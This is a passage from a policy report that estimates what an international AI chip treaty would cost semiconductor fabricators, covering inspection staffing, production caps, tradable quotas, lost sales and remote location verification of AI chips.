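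An interruption could cost far more. In the following quarter, an outage at a gas supplier sent impure gas into the Arizona fab and forced TSMC to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, cite a profit of just $1.4 million for that quarter. TSMC has not published the details, so the outage may not explain the whole fall in profit. Inspectors would not handle process gases, but a badly fitted sensor or a machine stopped for a check could spoil wafers too.

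Governments would pay for much of the checking outside the factory. BIS has asked for $450 million for the 2027 financial year, partly to fund more than 300 additional enforcement posts, according to Legis1. That budget would cover all American export controls, not just those on chips. An inspectorate for AI chips alone could cost less, but it would need more people inside factories.

Under a January 2026 rule, the United States already allows certain AI chips to go to China only after independent testing in the United States (BIS, 2026). Exporters must also certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers (Federal Register, 2026). Testing takes time, and so might the 14 days' notice in the MIRI draft if companies could not give it while the chips were still in production. Holding a $30,000 chip for 14 extra days would cost a company about $115, assuming capital costs 10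 per cent a year. The delay would cost more if the chip's price were falling or a finished data centre were waiting for it.

### Secrets and customers

The cost of leaked trade secrets is harder to estimate. If a competitor learned from inspection records how to raise its yield, the fabricator would lose sales for years, and the leak could not be undone. The American rule avoids part of this problem by relying on facts that a foundry and a packager can establish without the design file, such as the manufacturing process and the transistor count. Inspectors could use the same facts to identify AI chips, but they would still need scrap and yield records to find missing dies.

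The risk of leaks also affects where companies build. According to Patel and colleagues, talks about a TSMC fab in the United Arab Emirates reportedly collapsed, partly because of fears that technology would leak and partly because the US government wanted control of the site. TSMC denied having plans to build there. The case is weak evidence about inspections, but it suggests that governments may reject an otherwise attractive site to protect manufacturing secrets.

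Lost sales to non-parties would depend on who joined. SIA reports that American chip companies earn about 70 per cent of their revenue from customers abroad. Any plausible loss would be far smaller, because that figure covers all kinds of chips and most of the large buyers would probably be inside an agreement led by the United States and China. But if several rich countries stayed out, companies could also lose those countries' orders for ordinary advanced chips, since the MIRI draft restricts chip exports to non-parties at 28 nanometres and below.

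SIA also warns that foreign customers may redesign their products to replace American chips with ones that American rules do not cover. A broad agreement would leave customers fewer such alternatives, which is one reason a fabricator might prefer it to national controls.

### The price of making chips somewhere else

An agreement might allow companies to make AI chips only at certain sites, such as those that inspectors can reach easily. TSMC's American fabs give a rough idea of what that could cost. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has said that the company built the Arizona fab because the US government urged it to, and predicted that chips made there would be too expensive to compete.

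One estimate puts the gap between the cost of making chips in Arizona and in Taiwan at about 10 per cent, while other reports put it at 30 per cent. These figures are comparable only if they measure the same thing. An estimate of the cost of processing a wafer can leave out part of the cost of the building, and a higher price for customers may include extra profit.

WaferTech, the American fab that TSMC founded in 1996, had a larger cost gap with Taiwan than the lower estimate for Arizona. Patel and colleagues report that its operations took four years to settle down and that its profit margins on identical products stayed 20 to 25 per cent below those in Taiwan. That range could mean percentage points or a share of the Taiwanese margin. If the Taiwanese fabs kept half of each dollar of revenue as profit and both places charged the same prices, WaferTech's costs were 40 to 50 per cent higher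 on the first reading and 20 to 25 per cent higher on the second.

In Taiwan, TSMC can get almost anything it needs from suppliers within an hour. Most of its raw-material suppliers have not set up plants in Arizona, and permits take about twice as long in the United States. Manufacturing quality does not seem to be the problem. The head of TSMC Arizona said in 2024 that its early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable Taiwanese fabs. Patel and colleagues caution that the process was already mature and that most of the chips made in Arizona were small, which have higher yields than large AI dies.

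If an agreement moved half of AI wafer production to sites where wafers cost 10 to 30 per cent more to make, the average wafer would cost 5 to 15 per cent more. But the MIRI draft would let monitored factories stay where they are, mostly in Taiwan. The Arizona cost gap is therefore better evidence about an agreement that required factories in new places, perhaps because the parties did not trust factories on one another's territory. Building new factories would also take years, during which the existing ones would have to keep running or AI chips would become scarcer.

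### What could an idle factory make instead?

A strict cap would cause much larger losses. In the earlier illustration, a cap that allowed only enough production to replace worn-out chips would cut output by five-sixths. How much of the idle capacity could make other products depends on the type of factory.

For logic chips, SemiAnalysis forecast that AI would use 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. Cutting AI's use by five-sixths would free half of all those wafers. To fill the gap, other customers would have to more than double their orders, from 40 per cent of today's capacity to 90 per cent. With AI's share at 86 per cent in 2027, their orders would have to grow about sixfold. Phones and PCs could take some of the wafers, especially if AI orders had been crowding them out, but a sixfold increase is not credible. Much of the reported excess demand for these wafers also came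 from AI and would disappear under a cap.

Memory has better prospects. *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) attributes part of a global shortage of memory chips to the growth of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that AI takes half of all memory capacity and that the shortage has cut shipments of phones and PCs by 14 per cent.

Cutting AI's half of memory capacity by five-sixths would free about 42 per cent of the total. If phones and PCs use the other half and the memory in each device stays the same, making up the 14 per cent fall in shipments would take 8 per cent of total capacity, about a fifth of what the cap had freed. Cheaper memory would also lead manufacturers to put more into each device, so the true share could be much higher. Even so, ordinary buyers might not take everything AI companies gave up, despite the shortage, and prices would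 probably fall a long way before they did.

HBM makers already produce DRAM dies, so they could probably switch most of their HBM wafer capacity to ordinary memory after some changes, but they would have much less use for the machines that stack and join the dies. Advanced packaging has the same problem, because almost all its customers make AI chips. A cap could leave the stacking and packaging lines largely idle even while phone makers were short of memory.

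The cost of a cap to fabricators therefore depends heavily on its timing. A company that knew about it several years ahead could cancel a new packaging line or design a fab for other products, but one that had just bought the machines would have to write off much of their value.

### Separate lines and forbidden improvements

Separate lines for AI chips would make accounting easier but reduce a logic fab's flexibility. A fab that makes AI chips and phone chips on the same machines can switch between them when orders change. If it had to divide the machines, AI orders could be waiting while machines reserved for phone chips stood idle. Prototype wafers would be especially hard to separate, because one wafer may carry several customers' designs. Memory companies and packagers would lose less, because their AI lines do little else.

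A ban on better AI chips would cost companies the sales they had expected from those chips, but they could offset part of the loss by ending research and development on forbidden projects. SIA puts the American industry's spending on research and development at about 20 per cent of revenue. Companies could not recover what they had already spent, and some customers would keep old chips longer if no better ones were coming.

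The MIRI draft restricts new ways of making AI chips, which could also affect products unrelated to AI, because a finer manufacturing process improves phone chips as well as AI chips. If officials forbade such a process, phone users would lose the improvement. If they allowed it for phones, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used it to make AI chips.

### Lost profits and losses to society

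Some of these losses would be gains for other companies. SIA warns that if BIS refuses to approve the foreign subsidiaries of American packaging companies, foreign competitors will take the business. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000, and a rule shifts the order to a rival whose costs are $11,000. The first company loses $20,000 in profit and the rival gains $19,000, so society loses only the extra $1,000 of production cost.

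If a cap prevents the sale, a buyer who would have paid up to $50,000 loses $20,000 of benefit and the fabricator loses $20,000 of profit, so society loses $40,000. This assumes that the chip would have done harmless work and that the people and machines that make it can do other work worth $10,000. If the machines stand idle, the loss is greater. If the chip would have helped to create a dangerous AI, society may be better off without it, but the fabricator still loses the same profit.

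A cap on production would make chips scarcer and more expensive. If the price rose from $30,000 to $45,000, buyers would pay another $15,000 per chip to whoever held the right to make it. Fabricators might even profit from the cap if governments gave them production quotas for free. If governments auctioned the quotas, they would collect most of that gain instead. A company that claimed compensation based only on the number of chips it no longer makes would be leaving out the higher price of the chips it still makes.

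Logic foundries would have the heaviest accounting duties and the most secrets to protect, but they also have customers outside AI. Memory companies could probably convert more of their capacity to other products, though at lower prices than AI buyers now pay. Specialist packagers would have few other orders for their most advanced lines. Equipment makers might face few inspections of their own plants, but a cap would leave their customers little reason to buy new machines, and a research ban could stop them from selling better ones. They also rely heavily on China, which the House Select Committee on China describes as the largest market for chipmaking equipment. They could lose that market if China stayed out of the agreement. Even if China joined, the MIRI draft would let Washington block any sale there.

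## Estimating the cost to a fabricator

A search found no published estimate of what an AI chip treaty would cost a fabricator. The evidence on paperwork, escorts and lost orders comes from different rules and different companies, and nobody seems to have combined it into one figure. A government that wanted such a figure for negotiations would have to estimate what the fabricator would earn without the agreement, state what the agreement requires, choose a method and find inputs for it. It would then have to test how much the answer changes when the inputs change, and remove any loss it had counted twice.

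### The baseline and the rule

The baseline for the estimate is what the fabricator would have produced without the agreement, and last year's accounts are a poor substitute for it. Suppose AI orders would have grown by 30 per cent a year and a cap froze production at today's level. A fab that was already full would lose nothing, because it could not have made more wafers. Its owner would lose the new fabs it would otherwise have built, and by the third year would be making 54 per cent fewer AI wafers than in the baseline. An estimate for one fab can therefore show no loss from a cap while an estimate for the whole company shows a large one.

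The opposite mistake is to assume that a boom will last. A baseline that extended the chip shortages of 2026 for ten years would overstate the fabricator's losses from a cap.

The baseline should also include the rules already in force. Foundries pay to check their customers under the American Foundry Due Diligence Rule, so only additional checks count as a cost of the treaty. If the treaty replaced the American rule, a foundry might save money.

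The treaty's own rule is hard to define because the drafts leave much open. Besides monitoring and a possible production ban, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* suggests that members could stop non-parties from renting chips in members' data centres, which would reduce demand for new chips. These options would cost a fabricator very different amounts.

Anyone estimating the cost of monitoring alone still has to settle several points that the MIRI draft leaves to its unwritten annex. These include whether inspectors live near the fab or visit four times a year, whether they watch every production line or only those that make AI chips, whether finished wafers wait for clearance or ship immediately, and whether machines have to stop while inspectors take inventory. The estimator has to state these choices because they could account for most of the difference between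 two estimates.

### Adding up tasks and hours

The most direct method is to list every task that the rule creates and multiply:

yearly cost of a task = times per year × hours each time × cost per hour.

The estimator adds up the costs of the tasks and of purchases such as cameras, using data that have to come from people who know how the fab works. For example, a fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month and moves them in cases of 25 handles 9,600 cases a year. If an employee spends half an hour preparing each case's record for inspectors, at an assumed $150 an hour, the task costs $720,000 a year. If the fab's software can produce the record automatically, the task costs almost nothing once somebody has written the program.

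A small error in the estimate for one task becomes a large one when the fab repeats that task thousands of times. BIS's estimate for the foundry rule shows that the total can be far too low even when the list of tasks looks complete. The method also misses costs that are not tasks, such as orders a company turns away or machines that stand idle, so it suits monitoring much better than a cap.

### What other inspectorates spend

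Another approach is to look at what inspection costs in industries that are already inspected. Real budgets are much better evidence than guesses about hours, but dividing them by the number of sites can give a misleading cost per site.

Nuclear safeguards have the largest inspectorate. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million from the regular budget to nuclear verification in 2026. Capital spending and activities not yet funded bring the total to €223.7 million. The IAEA says its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024. The agency's head of safeguards told NEI Magazine that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023.

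The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the chemical weapons ban. Its budget decision for 2026 provides €33.2 million for verification and approves 210 industry inspections (OPCW, 2025). Dividing the budget by the number of inspections overstates the cost of each one, because the money also pays for other verification work.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the closest model for permanent inspectors, because it keeps resident inspectors at power plants. It must recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates, so it publishes the full cost of its staff's time. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets a rate of $337 an hour, which covers salaries, support staff and overheads. The rate is based on an assumed 1,481 hours of direct work per employee per year. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License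 Fees* lists a separate annual fee of $5.55 million for each operating power reactor, which pays for much more than resident inspectors.

The averages in the table follow from these figures. The two nuclear safeguards averages are approximate because they divide the 2026 regular budget by activity in earlier years.

| Regime | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | €171.4 million ÷ 1,300 sites | €132,000 per site per year |
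| Nuclear safeguards | €171.4 million ÷ 14,000 field days | €12,200 per inspector-day |
| Chemical weapons ban | €33.2 million ÷ 210 inspections | €158,000 per inspection |
| American power reactors | $337 × 1,481 hours | $499,000 per employee per year |

Inspecting the average nuclear site costs little because inspectors spend only about eleven days a year there. Many of the sites hold little material. According to an agency publication cited by Baker, taking stock of a large plant can occupy up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days. At the average cost per day, a visit by ten inspectors would cost between €860,000 and €1.7 million, or 6 to 13 times the yearly average for a site. A large chip fab would resemble big nuclear plants much more than the average site.

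The average cost of an inspection also differs from the cost of adding one more. The chemical inspectorate plans 31 more industry inspections in 2027 than in 2026, and its verification budget rises by about €963,000. If all the extra money paid for the extra inspections, each would cost about €31,000, a fifth of the average. The average includes laboratories, managers and equipment that an inspectorate has to pay for however many sites it visits. A new inspectorate for AI chips would have to set all of that up first, so the average is the safer guide to its costs in the early years.

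These are also mostly the inspectorates' own costs, and they leave out what the inspected company spends on escorts and records and what it loses when production stops. A nuclear inspectorate's budget might therefore help predict what governments would have to contribute, but be of very little use for estimating what TSMC would lose.

Baker's comparison with nuclear inspections is the closest thing to a published estimate of the losses from interruptions. Nuclear power accounts for about 0.4 per cent of world output, so if each plant loses two days of production a year to inspections, the world loses 0.002 per cent of its output. For AI, Baker assumes that examining one chip puts a hundred chips out of use for a day and, very cautiously, that AI chips produce all world output. The loss is then 0.006 per cent, about three times the nuclear figure.

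Baker calls these calculations, which concern interruptions at data centres, extremely rough. They assume that inspectors can check a fab's output without stopping production, for instance by watching what goes into and comes out of the machines. Baker warns that costs "could be much higher" if inspectors can't do this.

### Asking the companies

Fabricators know their own costs better than any outsider, so an estimator could survey them or study their accounts. A survey should ask about quantities that someone can check, such as hours worked, wafers scrapped and days of delay, because companies asked for a total cost in dollars may each include different things. The estimator should also separate one-off spending from yearly spending, and ask which of the new measures the company would have taken anyway to please its customers or protect its secrets.

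A company that opposes a rule has a reason to overstate the cost of complying when surveyed. It may also be honestly mistaken, because nobody has run a chip fab under treaty inspection. A survey before the agreement would collect forecasts, while one a few years later could collect records of actual costs. By then, though, companies would have found cheaper ways to comply, and the survey would miss any that had closed their AI lines.

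Financial accounts show totals more reliably than they show causes. Outsiders still cannot tell how much of the 2025 fall in profit at TSMC's Arizona fab came from the gas outage, and a compliance cost of $20 million a year would be much harder to identify. A published industry average would also come close to disclosing TSMC's own data, because the company is so dominant. An auditor with access to the fab's books could solve that problem, if the company agreed.

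### Modelling lost sales

Trade restrictions and caps reduce companies' sales, and a list of tasks won't capture that loss. The usual approach is to estimate how much a company sells to the affected customers, assume it loses some share of those sales, and work out the consequences. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, did this for the whole American chip industry in November 2025. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* models a complete loss of the Chinese market, which it presents as hypothetical, since actual American controls have been much narrower.

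The first step multiplies the world market in 2024 by China's share of demand and by American companies' share of Chinese purchases:

$630.5 billion × 24% × 50.7% ≈ $77 billion.

The other estimates are proportional to the lost sales. American chip companies spent 17.7 per cent of their revenue on research and development, so losing $77 billion in sales would cut that spending by about $14 billion, from $56.2 billion. Dividing the lost sales by revenue per employee gives a loss of over 80,000 of the industry's 345,000 jobs. Each of those jobs supports an estimated 5.7 others elsewhere, so almost 500,000 more would be lost. ITIF also models losses of 50, 25 and 10 per cent of sales to China, which reduce revenue by $38 billion, $19 billion and $8 billion respectively.

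For each type of chip, the model then divides the lost American sales among foreign companies in proportion to their market shares. South Korean companies gain the most, about $21 billion, mainly in memory, and Chinese companies gain $9 billion. After five years, American companies have 38 per cent of the world market instead of 48 per cent.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful, as ITIF partly acknowledges. The model assumes that American companies have the same share of Chinese purchases for every type of chip. This implies $20 billion of American memory sales in China, although China had barred products of Micron, the main American memory maker, from critical infrastructure in 2023. The model also assumes that employment falls in proportion to revenue, which fits fabs poorly because much of their cost is machinery.

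More important for AI chips, the model leaves out the possibility of selling to other buyers. A designer that had sold its whole output in advance could replace a Chinese order with the next one in the queue and lose very little. In a slump, it might lose the full value of the order. ITIF's method would produce the same estimate in both cases.

The model may also understate the long-term damage that worries ITIF most. ITIF argues that lower research spending would let foreign rivals catch up, but the model doesn't link research spending to later sales. In the model, American companies' share of the world market recovers slightly, from 37.8 per cent after five years to 39.5 per cent after ten, because their Chinese sales were growing more slowly than the world market and so the lost business matters less over time.

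ITIF concludes that the United States should "keep semiconductor export controls to a minimum". It accepts that national security matters, but its model doesn't assign security a value, so someone could accept all of ITIF's arithmetic and still favour controls. The House Select Committee on China, which has pressed for stricter enforcement, gives security much more weight.

The $77 billion would be a bad estimate of what an AI chip treaty would cost. It covers all chips, from processors to sensors. It also assumes that China stops buying from American companies, whereas the MIRI draft would make China a founding member and normally allow sales between members. In ITIF's model, rivals gain exactly what American companies lose, so the world industry loses no sales. A production cap would reduce the industry's total sales, because no other member could make the missing chips.

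The model does not even show whether a foundry would lose or gain, because it groups sales by the nationality of the company that sells the chip. If Nvidia lost a Chinese order to a Taiwanese designer, TSMC would lose Nvidia's wafers but might make wafers for the new supplier. The useful part of the method is its first step, which an estimator could repeat with one foundry's customer list.

### Monitoring one fab

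The rest of the arithmetic uses an imaginary logic fab, and all the figures except the American regulator's hourly rate are assumptions for illustration. The fab makes 20,000 wafers a month and sells them for $18,000 each, so its yearly sales are $4.32 billion. The agreement puts twenty inspectors there, requires $50 million of instruments that last five years, and delays each shipment by three days. The fabricator pays all the resulting costs.

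The cost of the delay is the return the company could have earned on its money during those three days. With capital costing 10 per cent a year, it is

$4.32 billion × 3/365 × 10% ≈ $3.55 million.

The first version of the estimate assumes an inspector costs $300,000 a year. The second uses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rate, which works out to $499,000 a year.

| Yearly cost, $ million | Inspectors at $300,000 | Inspectors at the regulator's rate |
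|---|---|---|
| Twenty inspectors | 6.00 | 9.98 |
| Instruments | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Three days' delay | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| Total | 19.55 | 23.53 |
| Share of sales | 0.45% | 0.54% |

The sourced rate raises the total by a fifth, but monitoring still costs little compared with the fab's sales. If each wafer yields 42 working AI dies, as in the earlier accounting example, the annual cost of $23.5 million comes to $98 per wafer, or $2.33 per die, while a finished chip might sell for $30,000.

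The estimate leaves out escorts for the inspectors and interest on the instruments, which tie up money just as delayed wafers do. Twenty inspectors working in shifts would put three or four people in the fab at any time, and the earlier estimate for escorting four was $3 million a year. Spreading the instruments' $50 million cost over five years at 10 per cent interest gives $13.2 million a year instead of $10 million. With both corrections, monitoring costs nearly $30 million a year, or 0.69 per cent of sales.

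The next table goes back to the $23.5 million estimate and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value used | Values tested | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 20 employees | 10 employees to 20 positions filled day and night | 18.5 to 72.6 |
| Instruments | $50 million | $25 million to $100 million | 18.5 to 33.5 |
| Delay | 3 days | 1 to 14 days | 21.2 to 36.5 |
| Yearly halt for stocktaking | none | 0 to 7 days | 23.5 to 81.5 |

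The high figure for inspectors comes from an ambiguity in the word "post". One employee doing 1,481 hours of direct work covers about a sixth of the hours in a year. If "twenty posts" means twenty people on duty at all times, the inspectorate needs 118 employees instead of 20, and their cost rises from $10 million to $59 million. If a treaty specified the number of posts without defining the term, estimates of staffing and cost could be wrong by a factor of six.

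An estimate based on nuclear safeguards is also high. Twenty inspectors would work about 3,700 eight-hour days a year. At the safeguards average of €12,200 per field day, and the IAEA's budget exchange rate of one euro to one dollar, they would cost about $45 million. The average is so high because it includes the cost of laboratories, equipment and analysts but is calculated per field day. An AI chip inspectorate would need some of the same support, so $10 million is probably too low for the whole system, whoever pays for it.

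Halting the fab for stocktaking matters even more. The calculation assumes that the fab saves 30 per cent of the value of the wafers it doesn't make, mostly in materials, and loses the rest. On that assumption, a seven-day halt costs $58 million, and a two-day halt, which Baker assumes for nuclear plants, costs about $17 million. Both figures could be too low, because wafers partway through a sensitive process might be ruined.

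A three-day delay costs little mainly because it holds up wafers rather than packaged chips. Holding an $18,000 wafer for three days costs about $15. After packaging, the 42 chips from that wafer are worth $1.26 million, and the same delay costs over $1,000. The chip designer would bear most of that, so an estimate limited to the fabricator could miss most of the cost of a late inspection. The cost can be higher still if the delay holds up a data centre, as the Carnegie model of late openings suggests.

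The table leaves out the risk of leaked trade secrets because nobody knows how likely a leak is, but one can calculate how likely it would have to be to matter. Suppose a leak reduced the fab's sales by 5 per cent for five years, and the fab again lost 70 per cent of the value of the lost sales. The loss would be $756 million. A one-in-32 chance of such a leak each year would add as much to the expected cost as all the monitoring.

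### Capping the same fab

If a cap leaves 20 per cent of the fab idle, the fab makes 48,000 fewer wafers a year and loses $864 million in sales. A company opposing the cap would probably quote this figure, but the actual loss is smaller. The fab no longer buys materials, gases and some of the power for the wafers it does not make, and it can use some of the idle machines for other customers.

Assume that these avoidable costs are 30 per cent of the price, or $5,400 per wafer. Each missing wafer then loses the fab $12,600. Assume also that the fab fills half its idle capacity with other chips at $12,000 per wafer. With the same avoidable costs, each replacement wafer earns $6,600. The yearly loss is

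48,000 × ($12,600 − 0.5 × $6,600) = $446 million.

That is 10.3 per cent of the fab's former sales and 19 times the cost of monitoring. Each percentage point of idle capacity costs about $22 million, nearly as much as the monitoring system.

Multiplying the lost sales by the fab's reported profit margin would understate the loss, because the company subtracts depreciation, the yearly share of what it paid for its machines, before reporting that margin. It bears this cost even when the machines are idle. With a margin of 40 per cent, this calculation would give $346 million before any reuse, against $605 million by the method above. Over several years the gap would narrow, as the company cancelled orders for new machines and employed fewer people.

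| Assumption | Value used | Values tested | Yearly loss, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity left idle | 20% | 10% to 50% | 223 to 1,116 |
| Idle capacity reused | 50% | 100% to none | 288 to 605 |
| Price of replacement wafers | $12,000 | $18,000 to $8,000 | 302 to 542 |
| Avoidable costs | 30% of price | 40% to 20% | 403 to 490 |
| Price of the remaining AI wafers | unchanged | 20% higher to 10% lower | gain of 245 to loss of 792 |

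The upper figure for idle capacity is realistic. In the earlier illustration, a cap that allowed only the replacement of worn-out chips cut AI production by five-sixths. If AI chips filled 60 per cent of this fab, such a cap would leave half of it idle and cost over $1.1 billion a year. This estimate still assumes the fab could find other work for half of the idle machines. That would be much harder if every advanced fab were looking for the same customers.

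The price of the remaining wafers is the only assumption in the table that can turn the loss into a gain. If the fab still sells 192,000 AI wafers a year, a 13 per cent price rise would offset the $446 million loss. That would add only about $55 to the cost of each working die, which the designer of a $30,000 chip could easily afford. Each 1 per cent change in the price moves the result by $35 million, more than the full cost of monitoring.

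Whether the price rose or fell would depend heavily on who held the right to make the permitted chips. If fabricators held it, designers would compete for a limited number of wafers, and the price would probably rise. If designers held it, foundries with idle lines would compete for their orders, and the price might fall. TSMC's dominance would weaken that competition but might not end it. Estimating what a cap costs fabricators therefore requires first a rule for allocating quotas, which the MIRI draft does not supply, and then better data on wafers.

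### Losses that appear twice

The final check is for overlaps. Suppose the ban on large training runs would by itself reduce the fab's orders by 15 per cent. A cap that idled 20 per cent of capacity would be responsible for only the last five points. Of the $864 million in lost sales, $648 million would have been lost even without the cap. If separate estimates for the ban and the cap both included that $648 million, adding them would count it twice.

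Lost sales to non-parties can cause the same error. If a fab loses 10 per cent of its orders because the buyers' governments stay out, and a cap cuts its total output by 20 per cent, the combined loss may still be 20 per cent rather than 30. The cap also reduces some monitoring costs, because the fab has fewer wafers to delay. In the example, a three-day delay would cost $2.8 million instead of $3.55 million if the fab refilled none of its idle capacity.

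A packaging line is valuable because of the income it will produce. An estimate that includes both the income lost over the line's remaining life and a write-off of its value therefore counts the same loss twice. The estimator can use either figure, but the write-off alone would omit any profit the company had expected above the cost of the machines.

Totals for the whole industry can similarly count the same cost twice. Companies pay for research out of revenue, so ITIF's estimated $14 billion cut in research spending is a consequence of the $77 billion loss and should not be added to it. If a fabricator pays $10 million for inspectors and the inspectorate lists the same $10 million in its budget, the total should include it only once. If the fabricator recovers the money by charging designers more, the total should include either the fabricator's payment or the designers' higher bills,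 not both.

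## Cutting the cost while keeping the ability to verify

Monitoring a fab cost little in the worked examples. The large costs came from moving small clusters, waiting and capping production, so those are the places to look for savings. A cheaper design must still let inspectors catch a serious violation, and it must be possible to build in time.

### Cheaper rules

The simplest way to save money is to monitor more data centres in place. At the prices assumed earlier, keeping one inspector on duty day and night costs $750,000 a year, which is $7,500 per chip for a cluster of 100 chips and $75 per chip for a cluster of 10,000. Moving chips costs about $2,780 per chip per year after the first year, so permanent guarding is cheaper for clusters above about 270 chips. The MIRI draft would require every covered cluster below 1,000 chips to move. Lowering that threshold to about 300 would spare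 many medium-sized owners the move and weaken detection only slightly, since an inspector would still be in the building. But the inspectorate would need about 5,000 people to guard a thousand such sites.

Starting with the largest clusters would keep initial inspection costs low. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database hold about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and keeping four inspectors on duty at each, day and night, would cost about $300 million a year. Until inspections extended to smaller sites, though, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in 12 days, while it would need 32 years to exceed Aguirre's. A looser limit would therefore let inspectors ignore small clusters for much longer, unless the owners combined them.

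Letting AI chips share a site with other computers would spare cloud companies the cost of separating them, but inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips were doing. Samar Ansari of the University of Chester points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Software that combines several signals, such as power use and network traffic, has recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. A compromise would keep the AI chips in the shared building but give them their own racks, power meter and network switch, so that inspectors could measure them separately.

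Armed forces and intelligence agencies will probably refuse ordinary inspections. Inspectors could count the chips at such a site without learning what they compute, which would reveal a missing chip but not a forbidden training run. The parties would therefore need a low limit on the total number of chips across all lightly inspected sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) suggests also recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, in a form that a verifier can check for tampering. This method does not address undeclared chips, and others would still have to judge whether the declared work is allowed.

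Companies could also design new fabs to be easier to inspect. In the imaginary fab, stopping production for a seven-day stocktaking cost $58 million. A layout that let inspectors count wafers and scrap while the machines kept running would save that much every year and might also improve the counts. Existing fabs would gain much less, because moving machines and walls would itself stop production.

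Requiring permission to ship chips is expensive because it leaves so many chips idle. Suppose companies sell $1 billion of AI chips a day, or 50,000 H100-equivalents at $20,000 each. If every chip waited 14 days for approval, $14 billion of chips would be idle at any time. At 10 per cent of their value a year, the delay would cost $1.4 billion annually. Under presumed approval, a transfer could go ahead unless the inspectorate objected within, say, three days, which would cut the yearly cost to $300 million. Inspectors would have less time to prepare, but they could still check the chips on arrival, and sellers with a record of missing shipments could still face the 14-day wait.

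### Letting fabricators trade production quotas

A production cap costs some fabricators much more than others. If they could trade quotas, those with other customers could sell theirs and make fewer AI chips, while those without could buy quotas and continue production. Governments already use this method to limit pollution, but nobody seems to have published a proposal to use it for chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe quotas as licences that governments would divide among manufacturers.

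Suppose two fabs like the one in the earlier estimate each have to make 48,000 fewer AI wafers a year. The first can fill all its idle capacity with phone chips, so it loses $6,000 per missing wafer. The second has no other customers and loses $12,600. Together they lose $893 million. If the second buys the first's right to make 48,000 AI wafers, the second cuts none and the first cuts 96,000. The first then loses $576 million, provided it can still find enough phone orders. The total loss falls by more than a third, and any price for the right between $6,000 and $12,600 per wafer leaves both fabs better off.

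Trading quotas would not make inspection less effective, because inspectors would count each fab's output anyway. The only difference is that they would compare it with a quota that changed from time to time. Like any other cap, the quotas would have to be set in H100-equivalents rather than wafers.

However, there may be too few sellers for a real market. TSMC has almost 90 per cent of leading-edge capacity and cannot gain much by trading with itself. Trade across borders could also concentrate production in one country, which would find it easier to break out of the agreement. The United States and China would probably insist on national limits, which would remove part of the saving.

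### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the time gives a maximum distance. If the exchange takes two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres from the server. Over ordinary fibre the limit is nearer 200, because light travels more slowly in glass. Several landmark servers in different directions narrow down where the chip could be.

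AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that GPS signals are easier to fake than this method's and often can't get through the walls of a data centre. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies already use signal timing to check which country their data are in.

Location verification is also cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, or less than $10 per chip if it covered only 100,000 chips. The chips would probably need no new hardware. The estimate doesn't seem to include staff to investigate chips that fail a check, who could easily cost more than the servers.

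Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared signal timing with other methods for catching smugglers. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Only signal timing and physical inspections met the researchers' four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them. The researchers still want inspections as a follow-up, because officials can use a wrong or missing answer to decide where to look, but it doesn't prove that anyone smuggled a chip.

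The study was about export controls, where the cheat is usually a smuggler, but under a treaty it might be a government. IAPS expects signal timing to deter most ordinary smugglers but says that technically advanced adversaries could still manipulate it. One weakness is the secret key, which someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead of by a secret key. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips, though only in small-scale tests.

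The imprecision of signal timing matters more for a treaty than for export control. IAPS puts its precision at about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, and CSET puts the best case at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is in China, but not whether someone has carried ten groups of 16 chips into the same building, which the MIRI draft forbids. Signal timing could therefore replace many checks on international shipments, but hardly any inside a city.

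This is the hardware mechanism closest to use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool checks the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers about 100,000 chips and that Nvidia gave no start date. Even if each of those chips had the computing power of three H100s, together they would make up only 1.5 per cent of the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

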